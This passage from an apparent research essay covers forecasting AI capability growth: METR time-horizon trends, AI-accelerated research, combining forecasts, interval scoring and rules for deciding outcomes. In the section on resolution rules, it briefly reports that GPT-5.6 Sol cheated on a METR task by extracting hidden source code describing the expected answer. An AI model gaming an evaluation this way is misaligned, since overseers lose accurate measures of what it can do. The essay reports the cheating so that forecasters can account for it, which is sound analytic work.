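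Cotra allows for a range of four to nine times, and guesses that the figure is now about ten because researchers have already made the easier discoveries. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, which is encouragingly close, although self-reports are weak evidence. On the same assumptions, AI that only doubled researchers' effective labor would raise overall progress by about 20 percent. Measuring how much AI speeds up researchers in a controlled study would therefore be a good test of METR's conclusion.

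Outsiders can't check METR's reasons for crediting AI, because Anthropic redacted them. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. The 80 percent figure is best treated as a well-informed expert judgment.

Waiting for proof also has a downside. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

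A forecaster who accepts that AI is speeding up research should avoid counting the effect twice. METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months already reflects at least some of the faster progress in 2026. At that rate, a time horizon of 27 hours grows to about 270 hours in a year. Speeding up the doubling by another factor of 1.9 gives about 2,200 hours, which makes sense only if the forecaster expects a second acceleration of the same size.

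### How much can judgment add?

A good reason to depart from a trend may still improve the forecast very little. Goel, Reeves and colleagues (2010), in *Prediction Without Markets*, compared prediction markets, which pool the judgment of people with money or reputation at stake, with very simple formulas. For football and baseball games, their formula for the home team's chance of winning was

b + (R₁ − R₂)/2

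where b is the rate at which home teams usually win, and R₁ and R₂ are the shares of recent games that the home team and the visitors have won. In baseball b is .54, so a home team that has won 60 percent of its games has a 59 percent chance against a visitor that has won half. For films, the formula used the number of screens and the number of web searches in the week before release. The table gives the RMSE of each method.

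| Outcome | Same forecast every time | Simple formula | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football, winning margin in points | 14.5 | 13.7 | 13.3 |
| Baseball, whether the home team won (19,633 games) | .50 | .49 | .49 |
| Opening revenue of 97 films, natural log | 1.90 | .69 | .65 |

The market's error was 3 percent lower than the formula's for football, 6 percent lower for films, and nearly the same for baseball.

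Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote the study, uses its results to argue that forecasting may be close to its limit, with most of the remaining error due to chance that no forecaster could remove. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander replies that leagues design sports to be hard to predict, using salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched. He also thinks the percentages make the market's advantage look too small. Knowing which football teams were playing and how good they were reduced the error by 0.8 points, and the market reduced it by another 0.4.

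The football formula achieved 68 percent of the market's reduction in squared error, relative to giving the same forecast every time. Marcel's result in 2014 was similar, at about two-thirds of Steamer's improvement. For films, the formula achieved 98 percent.

Goel and colleagues anticipated the objection about evenly matched teams. They rescored only the football games between a team with a winning record and one with a losing record, 37 percent of the total. Always giving the same forecast did worse on those games, with an error of 15.1 points, but the formula's error was 13.5, compared with 13.0 and 13.2 for the two markets. The film results also support Reeves, since film studios have no rule that keeps revenues close together. But cinemas give more screens to films they expect to be popular, so the film formula already included much expert judgment.

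Alexander was not convinced by the football test. He pointed to professional forecasters on Metaculus, who mostly answer questions about world events. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between a probability and the outcome, was .13 better than always answering 50 percent. The sports markets beat that guess by only .04. This shows that world events are easier to predict than games, but not that judgment adds more to a simple formula for world events than for games. Always answering 50 percent is a poor baseline for questions whose answer is almost certainly no, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month.

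AI progress is probably more like world events than like sports. Nobody designs it to be unpredictable, and much of the error in a forecast comes from getting the growth rate wrong, which someone who understood the causes might predict better than a trend line does. Judgment should therefore have more room to improve on the trend than it does in a football game, especially over several years.

An improvement on the simple trend is hard to detect over one year. In the two one-year tests of curve shapes, a trend with a four-month doubling time missed by only about half a doubling. That is less than the standard error of the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, the target of the first test. Even a forecaster who knew that model's true time horizon could easily have missed the published estimate by more than the trend did.

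### How many independent cases are there?

Anyone who says that judgment beats a trend, or that one formula beats another, needs enough cases to show it. Suppose the better method comes closer to the result 60 percent of the time. The table shows how often it would come closer in a majority of independent cases.

| Independent cases | Chance that the better method wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 68% |
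| 25 | 85% |
| 65 | 95% |
| 279 | over 99.9% |

RotoValue's main test of the 2014 projections covered 279 hitters. Rescaling the projections to the league average removed most of the error they shared. AI forecasters can't do this because the overall level is what they are trying to predict.

AI benchmarks have much more error in common, because the same few models set the records on most of them. Ge and colleagues fitted their curves to only 15 models, and on nostalgebraist's account the industry's trend after 2024 was for a time nearly the same as OpenAI's. If the forecast errors on n benchmarks have an average correlation of ρ, the benchmarks together are worth only about

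n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent cases. With a correlation of .5, five benchmarks are worth 1.7 cases and 20 are worth 1.9. Adding more can never bring the total above two. With a correlation of .2, 20 benchmarks are worth about four.

Nobody has a good estimate of this correlation. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament gave low probabilities to all four of the AI advances that followed, which suggests the correlation is high. Respondents to the 2025 AI Digest survey overestimated some results and underestimated others, which suggests it is lower. Even if the correlation were .2, with 20 new benchmark results a year and independent errors from year to year, it would take about 16 years to collect 65 independent cases.

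Goel and colleagues cite a series of studies by Spyros Makridakis and others, mostly on economic and business data, in which simple forecasting methods did almost as well as the most sophisticated ones. This is only a weak reason to start from a simple trend in AI, because the trends in those studies may have changed direction less often than AI trends do.

The shrinkage formula for hitters can also show how much to trust a forecasting method's record. If methods' true rates of beating a rival vary around 50 percent with a standard deviation of 10 points, c is .25/.01, or 25 contests. A method that has won both of its first two independent contests has a reliability of 2/27, or .07, and its estimated chance of winning the next one is 54 percent. Because past success raises the estimate so little, a forecaster who departs from the trend has to rely mainly on the evidence for that particular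 departure.

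## Combining forecasts, stating a range and keeping score

Averages of several projection systems have done well in baseball because the systems' errors partly cancel. AI forecasters often use the same data and make the same assumptions, so averaging their forecasts helps less.

### When averaging helps

Suppose two forecasts have errors e₁ and e₂, with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ, and neither is too high or too low on average. The error of their average is (e₁ + e₂)/2, and its variance is

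(σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂)/4

If the two forecasts are equally accurate, the error variance of their average is σ²(1 + ρ)/2. The average is better than the more accurate forecast alone when σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂ is less than 3σ₁². The table applies both results to a time-horizon forecast with a standard error of one doubling.

| Correlation of errors | Standard error of the average, if the second forecast is equally accurate | Largest standard error of the second forecast before averaging does harm |
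|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 doublings | 1.73 doublings |
| .5 | 0.87 | 1.30 |
| .9 | 0.97 | 1.05 |

If two forecasts' errors are independent, averaging them can reduce the error even when one forecast is much worse than the other. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging two equally accurate forecasts reduces the error by only about 3 percent, and adding a second forecast increases the error if it is more than about 5 percent worse than the first. Even the average of ten equally accurate forecasts with that correlation would have a standard error about 95 percent as large as that of a single forecast.

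Weak forecasters can make an average less accurate. In the Metaculus contest in the summer of 2026, the team of the ten best AI bots lost to the professionals by only 0.26 points per question, but Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots lost by 12.08. This is a reason to leave out forecasters with poor records, provided that the records are long enough to identify them in advance.

The formula assumes that neither forecast is biased. If both are one doubling too low, so is their average. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public were furthest below the outcomes. AI experts were also too low, as were the numbers Todd gave in March 2025 for a continuation of the trend. Averaging those four would have left most of the error. The heads of AI companies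 were mostly a little too optimistic, so including them would have made the average more accurate.

The AI 2027 scenario also predicted faster progress than occurred, though Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, later raised their estimate of the actual pace from 65 to 75 percent of the predicted pace. A forecaster who wants errors to cancel should look for people who disagree for different reasons, even if some of them have been wrong.

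Using several methods is not enough if they all depend on the same evidence. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues used at least six methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive, including extrapolating researchers' reported productivity and Anthropic's automation levels. The median dates ranged from February 2027 to mid-2028. Nearly all the methods rely on recent figures from Anthropic or on METR's study of the company, so if those figures are misleading, most of the dates will be wrong in the same direction.

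### Research on combining and on simple methods

*Golden Rule of Forecasting* (Armstrong, Green and Graefe, 2014) reviewed forecasting experiments, mainly in business and economics. Four of its guidelines concern combining forecasts. The last column gives the number of comparisons that measured the size of the effect.

| What the forecaster combines | Average reduction in error | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
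| Forecasts from independent judges | 12% | 10 |
| Different ways of extrapolating, or different data | 15% | 5 |
| Causal models with different information | 21% | 5 |
| Different kinds of method | 18% | 16 |

These gains are useful but far smaller than the disagreements among AI forecasts. The differences between the rows mean little with so few comparisons.

Armstrong and colleagues also cite two large contests between simple and complex methods. The complex method was Box-Jenkins, which chooses a statistical model to fit the patterns in each series. The simple methods included a damped trend, which extends recent growth but reduces it a little in each period, and the plain average of three simple extrapolations.

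In a contest on 29 series, the average percentage error was 28 percent smaller with the damped trend than with Box-Jenkins, and 27 percent smaller with the plain average. In a second contest, on 3,003 series, the advantages were 3 and 4 percent. The second contest is much better evidence because it had about a hundred times as many series. It supports the conclusion that the extra complexity didn't improve accuracy, but not that simple methods are far better.

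Armstrong and colleagues found no study in which any of their 28 guidelines reduced accuracy. Such a one-sided result calls for caution, because researchers may be less likely to publish failures, and the team of 274 bots shows that combining more forecasts can do harm. The paper also cites an audit by two of its three authors, which found that the United Nations climate panel's 2007 forecasts broke 72 of 89 forecasting principles. Global temperatures have since risen at least as fast as the panel projected. A forecaster can break many procedural rules and still be right, so we need to score the forecasts themselves.

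Their central advice is to stay close to past experience and distrust claims that things are different now. In March 2025, this advice would have favored the seven-month doubling time, which produced the worst of the three forecasts for November 2026. The advice is more useful for choosing a starting point than for deciding how far to move from it.

### A forecast for December 2027

The following forecast illustrates the procedure, and its weights and error estimates are partly judgment. The forecast is for the longest 50 percent time horizon of any public model in December 2027. It starts from the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026, 13 months earlier.

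| Doubling time | Doublings in 13 months | Horizon in December 2027 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 3.61 | 330 hours | 50% |
| 5 months | 2.60 | 164 hours | 35% |
| 7 months | 1.86 | 98 hours | 15% |

The 3.6-month rate gets the most weight because it is METR's latest estimate and is consistent with the pace since 2023. The seven-month rate, which describes the longer history, gets little weight. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, but METR's November figure shows no sign of that yet.

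A doubling time of five months is a compromise between the two, close to the shrunken estimate of 4.6 months calculated earlier. Damping the latest trend gives almost the same answer. If growth starts at one doubling every 3.6 months and the growth rate falls by 5 percent each month, the horizon reaches about 160 hours.

A prediction market supports roughly these weights. In March, Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* stood at 53 percent for a doubling time under four months, 35 percent for four to six months and 11 percent for anything longer. But this support isn't independent, because the traders had seen METR's earlier figures, and their forecasts were for 2026, not 2027.

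The weighted average is 2.99 doublings, which gives a median of about 215 hours. Averaging the hours directly would give 237, because the highest forecast has more influence on that scale. Equal weights would give 174 hours, which is only 0.3 doublings below 215, so the choice of weights makes a fairly small difference.

This average also does little to reduce error. The three forecasts are in effect three guesses about one growth rate. They all start from the same 27 hours, and METR will test them against the same result, so an error in either measurement affects them equally.

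### Why no expert or detailed model is in the average

An expert forecast and a detailed model would add more variety, but the available ones don't forecast this quantity. The expert panel surveyed in April 2026 predicted horizons at 80 percent success, and Lifland and colleagues' model gives dates for milestones rather than horizons in hours.

Converting a date into hours requires another assumption, about the time horizon required for the milestone. Kokotajlo thought that an automated coder, a weaker milestone than a superhuman AI researcher, would need a horizon of about one year of work, or 2,000 hours. Going from 27 hours to 2,000 in 13 months takes 6.2 doublings, or one every 2.1 months, which is much faster than any rate in the table.

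Lifland and colleagues think the superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development substantially. If they are right, 215 hours is far too low. However, they revised their dates sharply because of one report, as Cotra revised her horizon forecast after one measurement, and that revision now looks too large. It seems reasonable to raise the top of the range in response to their forecast but keep the median where it is. A forecaster who trusts their model more should raise the median too.

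### How wide should the range be?

An 80 percent range should leave a 10 percent chance that the result falls below it and a 10 percent chance that the result falls above it. Its width depends on four sources of error, measured here in doublings.

| Source of error | Standard deviation | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate over 13 months | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| A leading model above or below the trend | 0.5 | 0.25 |
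| Measurement of the 27 hours | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Measurement of the result in 2027 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Total | 1.44 | 2.06 |

With these weights, the three growth rates have a standard deviation of 0.66 doublings over 13 months. The table uses 0.8 because actual growth could be faster or slower than all three. The table's last figure is close to the error for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR measured when its tests were nearly too easy for the model. The new tests may be just as easy for a 2027 model. The error in the 27-hour estimate should be smaller because METR had just added longer tasks.

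Many forecasters treat the starting point as exact, which makes their ranges too narrow. Armstrong and colleagues cite a 1967 study of one-year forecasts of US national output, in which about 20 percent of the error came from wrong estimates of the current level. In the table above, the starting point contributes 17 percent of the variance.

The table leaves out errors that would shift the starting point and the result in the same way and so cancel, such as the systematic error in human completion times that ErnestScribbler examined. Those errors may no longer cancel if METR changes its tasks again.

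If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the 80 percent range extends 1.28 standard deviations, or 1.84 doublings, on each side of the median. That gives about 60 to 770 hours. The forecast becomes a median of 215 hours and an 80 percent range of 60 to 1,000 hours once it allows for the chance that AI greatly speeds up its own development.

This range is very wide. Even perfect knowledge of the growth rate would reduce the standard deviation only from 1.44 to 1.19, because so much of the uncertainty comes from measurement.

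### If the test can't measure the answer

METR added its warning about measurements above 16 hours in May 2026 and published results from longer tasks in November. For about six months, nobody could have settled a forecast that depended on whether a model's horizon was 20 hours or 40.

The problem gets worse as horizons grow. Fithian and Nguyen report that METR typically had about four people attempt each task. Timing four people on 50 tasks that each take 215 hours would require 43,000 hours, or more than 20 years of full-time work. METR could rely more on experts' estimates of task length, as it already has for many tasks, but the measurements would become less precise.

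A forecaster should therefore state a separate probability that no comparable measurement will be available. Given how often METR's tasks have become too short to measure new models, 40 percent seems reasonable for December 2027, though this is a rough guess. The range of 60 to 1,000 hours then describes the result METR would get if it had enough long tasks.

METR may also report only a minimum, such as "at least 100 hours." A minimum can't be compared with a median, but it can settle whether the horizon exceeds a given threshold, so the forecast should include probabilities for some thresholds. Given the errors above, the horizon has about a 78 percent chance of exceeding 100 hours and a 10 percent chance of exceeding 1,000.

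Leaving unmeasured cases out of the record biases it against forecasters who expected fast progress. A test is most likely to run out of hard tasks when models have improved unusually fast, so the forecasts that can be scored will come disproportionately from periods of slower progress.

### Write down the baseline and the rule first

A forecaster should record the baseline and its exact number before the result is known. Here the baseline can be the 4.6-month doubling time, which gives about 190 hours. That is less than a fifth of a doubling below the illustrated median, so the 2027 result will provide almost no evidence about whether the more elaborate weighting improved the forecast.

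The baseline should also be hard to beat. *Forecasting Methods and Principles* (Armstrong and Green, 2017) cites eight business comparisons in which prediction markets had 28 percent less error than no-change forecasts. For AI, a no-change forecast would put the horizon at 27 hours in December 2027, and almost any trend should beat it. Fithian and Nguyen compared their models with a stronger baseline, a variant of METR's method that had outperformed the published version on 11 of 12 measures.

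Next comes the rule for deciding the outcome. For the illustrated forecast, it could be:

- Take the longest 50 percent horizon that METR has published by March 31, 2028, for any model that was public by December 31, 2027. METR needs at least one or two weeks to test a model and sometimes publishes much later.
- Use the latest corrected value on that date, since METR sometimes revises its results.
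- Accept a new set of tasks only if METR has tested several older models on it and their horizons are within 25 percent of their earlier values.
- Count cheating as failure. If METR reports several figures, use the one that does this most strictly.

When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Two forecasters who hadn't agreed beforehand how to count such a run could disagree about who was right.

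Manifold's market has a clause that accepts a "clear successor" of comparable difficulty if the test changes. That is sensible, but someone still has to judge what counts as comparable. A numerical limit such as 25 percent is arbitrary, but nobody can adjust it later to suit a forecast.

Ideally, the person who judges a forecasting contest should not compete in it. Eli Lifland chose the scoring method and decided the outcomes for the 2025 AI Digest survey, and the AI Futures Project reports that he therefore kept his own entry anonymous on the leaderboard. This meant he would get no public credit for ranking high, but an outside judge would have been safer.

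### Scoring a range

Counting how often results fall inside a forecaster's ranges is a useful check, but it is easy to cheat. A forecaster who knows nothing about the subject could capture 80 percent of the results by giving absurdly wide ranges for eight questions out of ten and absurdly narrow ones for the other two.

The interval score prevents this by charging for width as well as for misses. For an 80 percent range it is

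width + 10 × distance by which the result falls outside

Lower scores are better. The multiplier is 2 divided by the 20 percent chance of a miss, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the range they believe leaves a 10 percent chance of a miss on each side. Measuring both terms in doublings makes sense because errors in a time horizon are proportional.

The table compares the illustrated range with a narrow one and an extremely wide one.

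| Result | 60 to 1,000 hours | 150 to 300 hours | 5 to 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 4.1 | 6.8 | 11.0 |
| 200 hours | 4.1 | 1.0 | 11.0 |
| 600 hours | 4.1 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| 2,000 hours | 14.1 | 28.4 | 11.0 |

The narrow range scores much better than the other two if the result is 200 hours. But if the errors are as large as assumed in the earlier table, the result has only a 27 percent chance of falling between 150 and 300 hours. On average, the narrow range would then score about 8.1 and the illustrated range about 5.1. The extremely wide range almost never misses, but its score of 11 is the worst of the three.

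One result can't show that a range was too narrow. In August 2026, even the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's model-based forecasts gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 in November. Lifland and colleagues then inferred a speed-up of 1.7 from METR's report. Events with a 4 percent probability happen about one time in 25, and the 1.7 figure depends on METR's guess about how much of the acceleration AI caused. But the project's first timelines model had also been too confident, so the forecasters have good reason to widen the next range. They published the miss themselves and began looking for its causes.

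### Improvement over the baseline

For median forecasts, Armstrong and Green recommend the relative absolute error, which is the forecast's error divided by the baseline's. A value below 1 means the forecast was better. If the longest horizon at the end of 2026 is 35 hours, Cotra's January forecast of 24 hours will be off by 0.54 doublings, and the baseline, the long-run trend of about 20 hours, will be off by 0.81. The ratio will be 0.67, meaning her error was a third smaller than the trend's. Her March forecast of over 100 hours will have a ratio of at least 1.9.

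The ratio can mislead when the baseline is almost exactly right. If the forecast misses by half a doubling and the baseline by only 0.05, the ratio is 10, and that one case could dominate an average of many. One remedy is to average a different measure, the forecast's error divided by the sum of the two errors, which is always between 0 and 1. Armstrong and Green mention a measure of this kind but note that only one study supports it. A simpler remedy that also works is to add up each method's errors across all the questions before taking the ratio.

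Ranges need a baseline too. A forecaster can build an 80 percent range from the simple trend's past errors and compare its interval score with that of their own range. The trend has so few past errors in AI that this baseline range will itself be uncertain.

### Signs of a bad procedure

The clearest warning sign is a forecaster who changes the weights after each new model. Moving all the weight from the seven-month rate to the 3.6-month rate raises the December 2027 forecast from 98 hours to 330, so a forecaster who chooses the weights after seeing part of the outcome can defend almost any result in between. Updating on new evidence is fine if the forecaster sets the formula in advance, keeps the old forecasts and scores them all. Cotra's two forecasts for 2026 are useful because she left the first one public.

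A record with no misses is also suspicious. If someone gives 20 independent 80 percent ranges of the right width, about four results should fall outside them. The chance that none will is about 1 percent, so a record with no misses probably means the ranges were too wide or the forecaster left some out.

A successful forecast is hard to judge without a baseline. If a forecaster predicts 200 hours for December 2027 and METR reports 200, the prediction will look impressive, even though the shrunken trend gives 190, which is almost as accurate.

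Testing a forecasting method on only a handful of cases is another weakness, even when the forecaster has followed every other rule. Armstrong and colleagues describe a published model for sales of high-technology products that its developers had tested on six observations from three products. When other researchers tested it on 55 observations from 14 products, they found no evidence that it was more accurate than a much simpler extrapolation.
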